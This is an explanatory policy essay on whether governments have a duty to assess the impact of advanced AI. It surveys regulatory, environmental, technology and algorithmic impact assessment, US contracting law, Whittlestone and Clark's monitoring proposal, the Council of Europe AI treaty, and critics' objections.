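# Government Responsibility for Assessing the Impact of Advanced AI

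## How governments already assess laws, projects and technologies

Impact assessment is a structured attempt to establish what effects something has had or will have, and on whom, to inform a decision. Governments have routinely produced such assessments since the 1970s, mostly of their own acts, such as setting a limit on a pollutant, building a dam or using a computer system to decide benefit claims. In recent years legislators, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether governments owe the public similar assessments of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, summarise a court judgment and answer questions about medicines, though nobody designed it specifically for any of these tasks. "Frontier AI", a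 phrase used in the names of laws and institutes, means the same as "advanced AI".

How much a duty to assess advanced AI would add depends on what existing procedures already cover. Four are relevant. A regulatory impact assessment is a government's comparison of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule with those of the alternatives. An environmental impact statement describes the effects a project would have on its surroundings. Technology assessment is publicly funded study of a technology's wider consequences, usually for a parliament. An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of one AI system's effects on people, done by the organisation that builds or uses it.

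### Regulatory impact assessment, step by step

In the United States, the procedure comes from *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which still governs how federal agencies make rules. President Trump amended it in February 2025 to cover agencies previously exempt from White House review, such as the Federal Trade Commission. The European Union's counterpart is the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), internal instructions for the staff who draft EU legislation.

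In the United States, review starts when an agency plans to regulate. The White House's amended *Executive Order 12866* (2025) defines the unit of review as a "regulatory action", a substantive step by which an agency issues a rule or expects to arrive at one. Even a notice of inquiry, in which an agency asks the public for information, counts if the agency expects a rule to follow. Agencies send a list of their planned actions to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the President's budget office, and mark the ones they think significant. OIRA then has ten working days to add others. A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or the environment. It is also significant if it may clash with another agency's plans, change the budget of a benefit programme or raise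 novel legal or policy issues, but then a shorter assessment is enough. The $100 million figure still appeared in OIRA's list of pending rules for 21 May 2026, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026).

The Commission requires impact assessments somewhat more widely. Its staff must write one for any initiative, legislative or not, that is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects or to involve significant spending, provided the Commission has a choice between policy options. But the initiative needs political approval first, and until then staff may not consult the public or begin substantive work. In both systems, formal evidence gathering begins only after somebody has decided that the government may act.

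The analysts next describe the problem and set a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the rule. European Commission staff must verify that the problem exists, identify who it harms and how badly, and judge how likely it is to persist if the EU does nothing. Their baseline must be "dynamic", meaning that it accounts for other policies and expected events. For example, suppose faulty boilers kill 100 people a year, and better designs would cut that to 80 within five years without a rule. If a safety rule would cut it to 60 by then, the rule would save 20 lives in the fifth year, not the 40 an analyst would get by comparing with today's figure.

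Analysts then compare options against that baseline. American agencies must consider alternatives to direct regulation, such as fees, marketable permits or the publication of information, as well as not regulating at all. They quantify costs and benefits as far as they can and describe the rest in words. Unless a statute requires otherwise, they should choose the approach with the largest net benefit, and they may adopt a rule only after a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs. They must use the best evidence they can reasonably obtain, but they can meet this standard with whatever studies exist and need not run experiments or collect new data. The Commission's staff compare their options on effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other EU policy, and must also report the effects on particular groups, such as small firms.

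Circular A-4 gives detailed American guidance on the arithmetic. Costs usually come early and benefits late, so analysts discount future amounts: a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. The 2003 version of the circular uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration's 2023 version lowered the standard rate to 2 percent. A benefit of $100 thirty years away is worth about $55 today at 2 percent, $41 at 3 percent and $13 at 7 percent, so the same rule can pass under one version and fail under the other. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and restore the old one. The budget office withdrew the newer version in February 2025, when it had applied to proposed rules only since March 2024, according to *Comparing the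 Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The public can then comment. American agencies should usually allow at least 60 days for comments on a proposed rule. The European Commission's standard for a public consultation is 12 weeks, and its report must address minority and dissenting views as well as the majority's.

A central office also checks the analysis. In the United States, OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft rule and its analysis, and an agency generally cannot publish the rule until OIRA has finished or the time has run out. OIRA can return a draft with written reasons, and if it and the agency cannot agree, the President or Vice President decides. After publishing the rule, the agency must publish its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body within the Commission, reviews the assessment and gives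 an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After two negative opinions, only the Commission vice-president responsible for regulatory policy can let the proposal go forward. The finished assessment goes to the European Parliament and the Council with the draft law. It should be understandable to non-experts and no longer than 40 pages, excluding annexes.

As the last step, officials review years later whether the rule worked. American agencies must keep a programme for reviewing significant existing rules and deciding which to change or drop. The Commission has its staff plan this review from the start. An impact assessment must name the indicators that a later evaluation will use to judge the law, and the evaluation should look for effects that nobody foresaw.

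Governments do not always follow this sequence, and the gap is well documented in Europe. In a reply to a Commission consultation, the environmental law organisation ClientEarth (2026) quoted a count by the European Parliament's research service of 80 legislative proposals since December 2024. Only 18 came with an impact assessment, and 25 of the other 62 had or would get a thinner analytical paper. The guidelines do not require an assessment for every proposal, so the 62 without one did not necessarily all breach them, but most of the proposals reached legislators without the full procedure.

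The European Commission responded by changing the procedure in April 2026. Under its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), "targeted" initiatives, which adjust an existing law without significantly altering its aims, need only a lighter assessment, and urgent initiatives follow a faster track. In exceptional cases, staff may skip the assessment and publish an analysis up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal, too late to inform the Commission's own decision. The reform took effect at once, although the Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the 2021 guidelines at the end of August.

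The Commission expects the change to produce more assessments, because proposals that now get none would get a short one. The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), expects the opposite. His main point is that the Commission itself decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and the Scrutiny Board may judge the quality of an analysis but not whether the Commission chose the right track. He cites the "omnibus" packages of 2025, which the Commission presented as simplification though they substantially changed the scope of laws on corporate sustainability. That precedent gives his worry some weight. Which of them is right will depend on whether the short assessments mostly replace full ones or mostly go to proposals that would otherwise get none, and the reform is too recent to tell.

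Neither side disputes that major amendments can go unassessed. The Parliament and the Council often rewrite a proposal heavily. According to the European Commission, the Parliament has stopped assessing its own substantial amendments, and the Council never started assessing its own. The published assessment may therefore describe a proposal very different from the law they pass.

### Projects, technologies and single AI systems

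The environmental impact statement is the oldest of these forms of assessment in American law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must prepare one before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Granting a permit can count as an action, so a private pipeline may require a statement. The agency describes the foreseeable effects and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Other agencies and the public comment on a draft. The agency must consider the effects but does not have to choose the least harmful option. In the EU, the developer writes the equivalent report and a national authority examines it.

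If a data centre for training AI models needs a federal permit and the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, the statement will cover water, electricity, noise and land, but not how the models affect the people who use them or the people whose work they take over.

Technology assessment examines a technology itself and does not require a proposed rule. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it cut the office's funding in 1995, and the German, British and European parliaments still have similar units. Typically a committee asks for a study, the unit's analysts spend months on it with outside experts, and legislators receive a report on the likely consequences and the policies open to them. Of the existing forms of assessment, this is the closest to what a public assessment of advanced AI would be, but a study begins only when somebody with standing asks for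 one, and legislators are free to ignore it. The analysts also depend largely on published research and voluntary interviews with companies, since parliamentary units of this kind generally have no power to demand a firm's internal data.

Algorithmic impact assessments examine AI one system at a time. Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the rest of the federal government, is a scored online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision at stake, including how long its effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover matters such as consultation, data quality and appeals. A department that earns at least 80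 percent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, which determines safeguards such as how much human involvement a decision needs.

Because of the threshold, a single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III, "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and it drops to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III. Officials who do not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since it withholds credit, but for risk questions it means that ignorance about a system's effects lowers its rating. That would be a serious defect in any assessment of a technology whose effects are mostly unknown.

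The department that wants to use the system fills in the questionnaire itself, once at the start of design and again before the system goes live. It must publish the final result on a government website and revisit it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The April 2023 version of the underlying policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, covers only systems that help to make an administrative decision about a client, and only once they are in production. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The 2023 version excludes a chatbot that millions of Canadians use at home and a model that a company is still testing. Each form describes a single system, so no form records the combined effect of many systems on, say, the market for translators.

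### Where advanced AI falls through

A regulatory impact assessment begins only when someone proposes a rule. In the United States, a company's release of a new AI model does not trigger review under Executive Order 12866, however large its effects, because OIRA may review only regulatory actions that it or an agency has identified as significant. The European Commission likewise begins an assessment only once it has an initiative to assess, such as its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

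One principle in the American order concerns the technology itself rather than the rule. In setting their priorities, agencies must consider the risks of the various "substances or activities" within their jurisdiction. This is weak support for an assessment of advanced AI, because the principle applies only "to the extent reasonable" and has no deadline of its own, and because a general-purpose model falls partly under many agencies without clearly belonging to any one of them.

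Regulatory impact assessments and assessments of advanced AI use different baselines. In a regulatory impact assessment, the baseline is the world without the rule, including any technology that is already spreading. The analyst therefore takes advanced AI's effects on jobs, fraud or medicine as given and counts only how much the rule would change them. An assessment of advanced AI has to estimate those effects themselves, by asking what would have happened if the technology had not existed or had spread more slowly. If an agency proposed a rule on advanced AI, it would need such estimates for its own baseline, and without earlier work on the technology's effects it would be guessing.

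When governments make fewer rules, they also produce fewer assessments. A White House order of January 2025 requires an agency that proposes a regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. Repeals can need analysis too, but they concern subjects that are already regulated, so they do not produce assessments of a technology that has no rules of its own.

This arrangement is deliberate. Executive Order 12866 assumes that private markets are the best engine of growth and that agencies should regulate only where the law requires it or there is a compelling public need. The procedure is a check on the state, so it puts the burden of analysis on those who want a rule. For advanced AI, this means officials must document the expected costs of acting, but nobody has to document the costs of inaction until somebody proposes to act.

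| Form | What sets it off | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact assessment | A government's plan for a significant rule or initiative | The agency or Commission department behind the plan | OIRA or the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, legislators, the public | Technologies for which nobody proposes a rule |
| Environmental impact statement | A major project or permit with significant environmental effects | The responsible agency (US) or the developer (EU) | The deciding authority, other agencies, the public | What people do with the product once the project exists |
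| Technology assessment | Usually a request from a parliamentary committee | Analysts in a parliamentary unit, with outside experts | Legislators, the public | Company data that firms choose not to share |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (Canada) | A department's plan to automate a decision about clients | The department itself | The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the public | Private use, systems still in testing, combined effects of many systems |

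## Should assessing advanced AI be a duty of the state?

Under existing procedures, no official has to study a technology until somebody proposes a rule, a project or a purchase. A government could choose to assess advanced AI before then, much as it chooses to fund museums. The stronger claim, that it must do so because assessment is a core function of the state, can mean three different things.

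A state duty to assess advanced AI can mean that the government must know AI's effects, whoever studies them, that it must pay for the work, as it pays for much basic science, or that officials must do the work themselves, as police officers do when they arrest a suspect. A government can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, a ministry that funds a university study but never reads it has paid for the work without learning anything. A ministry can also learn about AI-assisted fraud from a bank's published study, which it neither funded nor produced.

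### What American law reserves for officials

US contracting law has a test for whether officials must do work themselves. Federal agencies may hire contractors for most tasks, but not for an "inherently governmental function", which a 1998 statute defines as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The most detailed guidance is *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office. The office wanted a single definition for all agencies, but there were still two main ones in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Definitions of Inherently Governmental 2014* (2014).

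Under the letter, a task is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether the task involves sovereign powers, such as arresting people, sentencing them to prison or representing the United States at an international body. The second is whether whoever does the task can commit the government to one of several courses of action, with no existing policy to limit the choice and no official to review it. Gathering information for officials and advising them are not normally inherently governmental.

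So contractors could do most of the work in an impact assessment. A university could run the surveys, and a private laboratory could test what an AI model can do. Officials would have to make the decisions that follow, such as setting an agency's policy or approving a licence, both of which the office lists as inherently governmental.

The office also recognises two kinds of work that contractors may do under conditions. Some tasks are "closely associated" with governing, including policy analysis, inspection services and work that gives access to confidential business information. Testing a company's unreleased model would probably be one of these tasks. An agency must give special consideration to using its own employees for them, and supervise contractors more closely if it hires them. Other functions are "critical", meaning the agency needs them to keep control of its mission. The agency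 must employ enough people with the expertise to define what it needs from these functions, check the contractor's work and continue the work if the contractor fails.

Suppose an agency hires a laboratory to test whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The laboratory may choose its methods and recommend a conclusion. But if nobody at the agency can tell a good test from a bad one, and officials approve whatever the laboratory recommends, the laboratory has in effect made the decision, which the letter forbids. American law therefore lets the government buy tests as long as it employs people who can judge them.

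The letter covers who does the work once an agency has decided to do it, but it does not oblige an agency to start. The office also states that the letter creates no right enforceable in court. Its basic prohibition survived the 2025 rewrite of the federal procurement rules. The marked-up copy in the law firm Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025) shows that officials cut much of the text on planning purchases but kept the ban on contractors performing inherently governmental functions.

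### Why markets produce too little of this knowledge

The argument that a government must assess AI's effects, or at least fund the assessment, rests mostly on economics. Knowledge of a technology's effects is a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and, once it is published, it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. Suppose a study of AI diagnosis would cost $10 million and be worth $1 million to each of 50 hospitals. The study is worth $50 million in total, but no single hospital would buy it, and each would prefer that the others pay for it and share the results. A government can tax everyone a little and commission the study.

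This argument supports public funding for assessments but does not require public employees to carry them out. It also applies between countries. If British officials publish a careful test of a model, Canadian officials can read it for free, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Harm to third parties strengthens the case for a state duty. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool loses customers if the tool works badly, but not if a customer uses it to trick a pensioner out of her savings. The company bears her loss only if a court orders it to compensate her, and she would first have to show which tool the fraudster used. The company therefore has little reason to fund research into such losses, and may have reason to avoid it, since a study that documents harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. The argument is weaker when the people harmed are the company's own customers,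 who can complain, leave or sue.

Developers also know more than anyone else about their models. They have internal test results, records of what users do and plans for the next release, while outsiders see only the product and what the company publishes. Sellers know more than buyers in most markets, but buyers usually catch up by using the product. A customer can learn within an hour of using a chatbot whether it writes good letters, but not whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

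Customers, investors and insurers can ask for the information needed to assess an AI model as a condition of doing business, but a developer can refuse and deal with others. Only a state can require an unwilling company to answer and punish it for refusing. The European Union already does this. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, published when more of the law took effect in August 2026, every developer of a general-purpose model must document technical details for regulators, and companies that break the rules risk fines set as a percentage of their worldwide turnover. However, compulsion is necessary only to obtain the data, which independent researchers could analyse once a regulator has them.

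Together, these arguments give good grounds for a state duty to know the impact of advanced AI and for some public spending, but much weaker grounds for a duty to do all the assessment itself.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The best-developed argument for a public role predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Jack Clark worked, and still works, at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it would be among the companies that governments monitored.

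Whittlestone and Clark start with the statistics governments already collect. Officials use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they relied on basic data about citizens' health. Governments had nothing similar for AI. They convened experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

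The comparison is useful because statisticians publish inflation figures every month, whether or not anyone has proposed a change in policy, so a central bank can see a problem before it decides to act. A regulatory impact assessment, by contrast, comes after someone has proposed a policy.

The comparison with inflation statistics is weaker in other respects. Statisticians broadly agree on how to measure the price of a basket of goods, and shops do not set prices to influence the index. There is no agreed unit of AI progress or AI harm, and a developer can train a model to do well on a published test. Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments convene experts to agree on measures, or pay for new ones, but they say little about developers gaming the tests. An inflation figure shows that prices rose but not why. Similarly, a count of AI systems in use would not show their effects, and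 an analyst would also need a baseline to estimate them.

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating measurement over time to detect changes. They would apply both to two broad subjects.

The first is AI systems already in use, for which Whittlestone and Clark's main example is face analysis. In 2018 the academic *Gender Shades* project found that commercial systems performed unevenly for people of different sexes and skin types, and IBM responded by updating its product. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found large demographic differences and published about 1,200 extra pages of technical analysis. Both were occasional audits, and because companies update their systems all the time, Whittlestone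 and Clark wanted governments to test them continuously. They also noted that *Gender Shades* had built on a dataset and method from the government agency, so public measurement had made the private audit easier.

The second subject is the research that leads to new systems. Governments could count papers, track scores on standard tests, and estimate the computing power and money behind the largest projects. Where no good test exists, they could run a competition. Amazon ran one from 2015 to 2017 to compare how well warehouse robots could pick items and stow them on shelves. Amazon then stopped, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, because progress was slower than it had hoped. That result would have interested a labour ministry worried about warehouse jobs.

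They list six uses for the results, from checking whether systems comply with regulation to giving early warning of risks. One is a public ranking, like the American Energy Star label for efficient appliances. The ranking would reward companies for fairer or less wasteful systems without any new rules.

They propose that governments should set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies could do much of the rest. They give three reasons for keeping this core work in-house: the findings are more likely to fit the decisions officials face, public servants gain skills that other departments can draw on, and a government that owns its tools can reuse them for new questions and depends less on suppliers. This division of labour happens to match the American contracting test quite closely, since officials still choose what the public needs to know.

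They suggest starting with pilot projects, such as tracking which economic tasks AI systems perform, recording cases of harm across a country, or working out who controls the chips, data and skilled people that AI development needs. Their main worry about implementation is that the measurement body could have no connection to the officials who make decisions, so they would tie each early project to a specific request from policymakers.

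Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to rely on published research and what an ordinary customer could see, not on privileged access to companies' internal information. Their proposal therefore does not use the state's unique power to compel disclosure. This seemed a minor limitation in 2021, because leading laboratories published a great deal.

### Testing the three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt their proposal. They gave no dates or probabilities and wrote that "some version" of each outcome would occur, so it is easy to find events that fit. Governments also adopted part of the proposal. In 2023 Britain founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with its own institute. Events since 2021 therefore show what happens when governments do some monitoring, mostly of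 models' capabilities and much less of their effects.

"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", published in 2021, predicted first that companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI that harms outsiders, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. It listed deepfakes, realistic fake images or video of real people, among the existing problems. In January 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that users were having its built-in chatbot, Grok, make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The paper predicted this kind of harm, but a lack of monitoring explains little of what happened. Ofcom learned of the problem from public reports, without any monitoring programme, and already had a legal tool in the Online Safety Act of 2023. The EU's duty to label deepfakes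 took effect only in August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed such a duty in April 2021, so the delay was in making the law rather than in noticing the problem.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that the gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen, and that officials, surprised by new products, would make hurried and imprecise laws. This prediction has held up best. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. This confirmed the prediction but also weakened their proposed method, because they had expected officials to estimate such things by reading papers.

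The history of the EU's AI Act fits the rest of the prediction reasonably well. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so its impact assessment did not cover any. National governments had begun to draft some before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but its success made them central to the negotiations, and legislators agreed on the rules about a year later. They had no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is, so the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Better measurement might have given legislators a more precise one, though nobody can say how much that would have improved the law.

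Whittlestone and Clark's third prediction was that private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served commercial ends, and private organisations did move in. In a well-known case, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Anthropic, Clark's own company, has since 2025 published data on the kinds of work people do with Claude. These data are free and useful to economists, so "narrow commercial interests" is too harsh a description, but they cover only one company's users, and the company decides what to release.

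Public bodies have been slower than private ones to assess AI, but some have started. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI since 2023. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026), a July 2026 European Commission plan includes an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models, which the Commission expects to be working in 2027, six years after Whittlestone and Clark's paper.

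### What the AI treaty requires

A duty could also come from international law. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature. Legal scholars generally describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

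Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for the severity and likelihood of the effects. They must continue throughout a system's life, include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. Parties must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

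This duty is to make sure that assessment happens, so a government could satisfy it by ordering companies to assess their own systems, without employing any testers. The duty also doesn't cover every impact of advanced AI. A fall in wages, for instance, would matter under Article 16 only through its effect on rights or democratic institutions. The treaty also leaves out national defence and, with some exceptions, research on systems not yet available for use. The research exemption excludes most of what happens inside an AI company before a release.

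The state's duty is even looser for AI activity by private companies. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires each party to address the risks and impacts of this activity, either by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to existing law for companies in the EU.

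None of this is binding as treaty law yet. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and the EU was still the only one to have ratified (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Four more signatories must ratify, and at least three of them must come from the 15 Council of Europe member states on the list, because the EU is not itself a member.

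Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. Ratifying is more work than signing, since it can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new domestic law. And once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will begin to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, which some may not welcome. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the newspaper reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far mostly a statement of support. In the meantime, the general law of treaties still requires signatories not to act in ways that would defeat the convention's purpose.

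Article 16 is therefore evidence that governments are willing to endorse a duty of assessment in principle, but poor evidence that they accept a duty to investigate for themselves.

### The case against a special role

Many critics of AI regulation doubt that a government could assess the impact of advanced AI even if it tried. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, argued this from the history of electricity in *Shaping the AI Revolution* (2024). Two decades after Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, fewer than 5 percent of Americans had electricity at home, but by 1930 most homes, offices and factories had it. Ball points out that nobody in 1879 could have guessed that electric motors would lead to assembly lines, or that household appliances would help women to enter the labour market and politics. These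 effects depended on millions of later decisions about how to use the technology. He concludes that people discover a technology's dangers by using it widely, and that "risks must be observed before they can be mitigated."

This argument is persuasive against an official forecast of what AI will do to society, but less persuasive against measurement. Ball can state how many American homes had electricity because somebody counted them, and a government can count without predicting anything. He himself urges states and cities to gather information quickly.

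Ball's advice to learn from use also assumes that a society can correct its mistakes after seeing them. Peter Barnett challenges that assumption in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

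He argues that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor, while a small cluster is enough to run the finished model. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to estimates he cites. At the slow end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years, with the same chips and training time. At the fast end, it would need about three in two years. If a government waited to observe the danger, training might by then use too few chips for it to monitor.

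Barnett wants to preserve the option of restraint, which is a more ambitious aim than assessment. His argument depends on the disputed premise that catastrophically dangerous models are a realistic prospect, and his estimates range very widely. But his disagreement with Ball is fairly clear. Little is lost by waiting for evidence from ordinary use if people can repair whatever damage AI does, but if some of the damage is permanent, someone has to assess AI earlier, which raises the separate problem of when to do it.

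Other critics accept that governments need information but think they already have the means to get it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case most broadly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology improves fast. They recommend building resilience, a society's general ability to absorb shocks, over trying to control who can build powerful models. If they are right about the pace, governments will have time to detect the important changes through labour surveys, crime figures and hospital records.

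Existing law would deal with much of the harm. Fraud, theft and assault have been illegal for centuries, and Ball wants governments to regulate such conduct whatever tools the offender used. Models change quickly, so rules about them soon go out of date, while society's views on fraud hardly change.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Ball do not oppose a public duty to understand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI's risks and to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. Ball wants agencies to have adequate staff and budgets, and technical tools to enforce the law. The disagreement is over whether AI needs a dedicated assessor.

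Ordinary statistics rarely identify causes. A labour survey can show that fewer translators have jobs, but not whether AI, a recession or cheaper competitors abroad were responsible, unless someone has also recorded which firms adopted AI and for what. The criminal law has a similar gap. Police and prosecutors need an offence and an offender, and they have neither when a small loss is spread over millions of people or a harm breaks no law. Even building resilience requires some knowledge of what is coming, because a health ministry and a software agency compete for the same budget. This suggests that existing bodies could do much of the work if they were given better questions about AI, which is close to the cheapest version of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, extra money for teams that already do similar things.

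Scrutiny can also delay products that people need. The harm from a delay is hard to see, because a patient whose illness an AI system would have caught a year earlier will never know it. The victim of a faulty system may make the news, so officials have an incentive to be too cautious. Ball objects in particular to proposals that developers certify their models as free of risk before release, which he considers impossible because laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything users will do. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, a November 2026 article by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that pauses, bans on new data centres and expansive regulation would together hold back American companies and limit the economic benefits.

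Neither author estimates how large the losses would be, and both object mainly to restrictions on release. A government can test a model already on sale, measure how people use it and publish the results without delaying anyone. Castro's own agenda includes more federal money for AI safety research and support for CAISSI, the US government's AI institute. Companies would still have to spend staff time answering officials, which burdens small firms most, and confidential information can leak.

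Opponents also reasonably fear that the arrangement would not stay voluntary or harmless. After an official body has declared a model dangerous, politicians will find it hard to leave it on the market, so a programme that began as measurement could become a form of licensing. This is a reason to write down in advance what a finding can lead to. Findings can also help products, since a hospital that hesitates to buy an AI system may go ahead after an independent test shows that it works.

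The remaining objection is that the companies can do this themselves. They have the models, the data, the specialists and the computing power, and they can run a test the day a model finishes training. They have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Leading developers already publish long safety documents with new models, and in September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. An AI institute that pays public-sector salaries may struggle to hire people who could find anything the companies missed.

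Companies choose what to test and what to publish, and a company that finds a serious problem just before a rival's launch has a strong reason to treat it as minor. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards and "mark their own work". Current practitioners seem to share the concern. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 report on 26 crisis simulations, recommends that governments become able to evaluate advanced AI independently instead of relying on laboratories' own reports. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts, but they were reacting to invented crises caused by a hypothetical AI far beyond existing systems. The recommendation is therefore informed opinion about what governments lack and does not show that self-reporting has failed.

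Private verifiers working under licence or contract could remove part of the conflict of interest. They could also protect assessments from governments, which are not neutral either because they buy AI, want their own companies to win and may pressure assessors whose findings embarrass them.

No company, however honest, can see the combined effect of everyone's systems. A developer knows what its own customers do, but not how many of the people who lost money to a fraud or failed to find a first job were affected by a competitor's model, or by several models at once. Finding out requires combining records from rival companies, employers, banks and hospitals. Most of these organizations have no reason to share their records with one another, and the law forbids them to share some of them. A government can change that law, and it already holds many of the records.

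## What an assessment of advanced AI has to cover

Officials assessing advanced AI must set the scope themselves because, unlike in a regulatory impact assessment, no proposed rule defines it. If a ministry wants to limit lead in paint, for example, its analysts study paint makers, painters and children, and can leave out almost everything else. An assessment of advanced AI could cover one model, one product that runs on it, the use of AI in one sector such as medicine, or the combined effect of all AI systems on society. The choice matters because findings at one level often do not apply to the next.

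### From one model to a whole society

How much harm a product does depends on how its model is used, as well as on the model's error rate. Suppose a model invents a legal precedent in one of every 100 documents it drafts. A law firm whose staff check every citation loses some time. A website that sends 10,000 drafts straight to tenants fighting eviction misleads 100 of them. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), a survey of AI's benefits and risks, describes an image-recognition model that mistook a stop sign for a yield sign after researchers altered the picture too slightly for people to notice. Whether a car with that model would drive into the junction depends on its maps, its other sensors and whether the driver is watching.

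A product's benefits can also disappear as more people use it. Suppose 100 people apply to a firm that will interview ten of them. In a trial, a few applicants get an AI tool that improves their letters, and their chance of an interview rises from 10 to 15 percent. Once all 100 use the tool, the firm still interviews ten, so the average chance is 10 percent again. The trial measured the tool's effect correctly, but the gain came at the expense of applicants without it.

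Many systems together can fail in ways that none of them would alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about 36 minutes. According to the survey, automated trading programs caused the crash because they weren't supervised closely enough. A regulator who had tested each program separately might have found nothing wrong. Driverless cars could pose a similar problem. If ten manufacturers buy the same vision system and it fails in heavy snow, all their cars will fail in the same storm.

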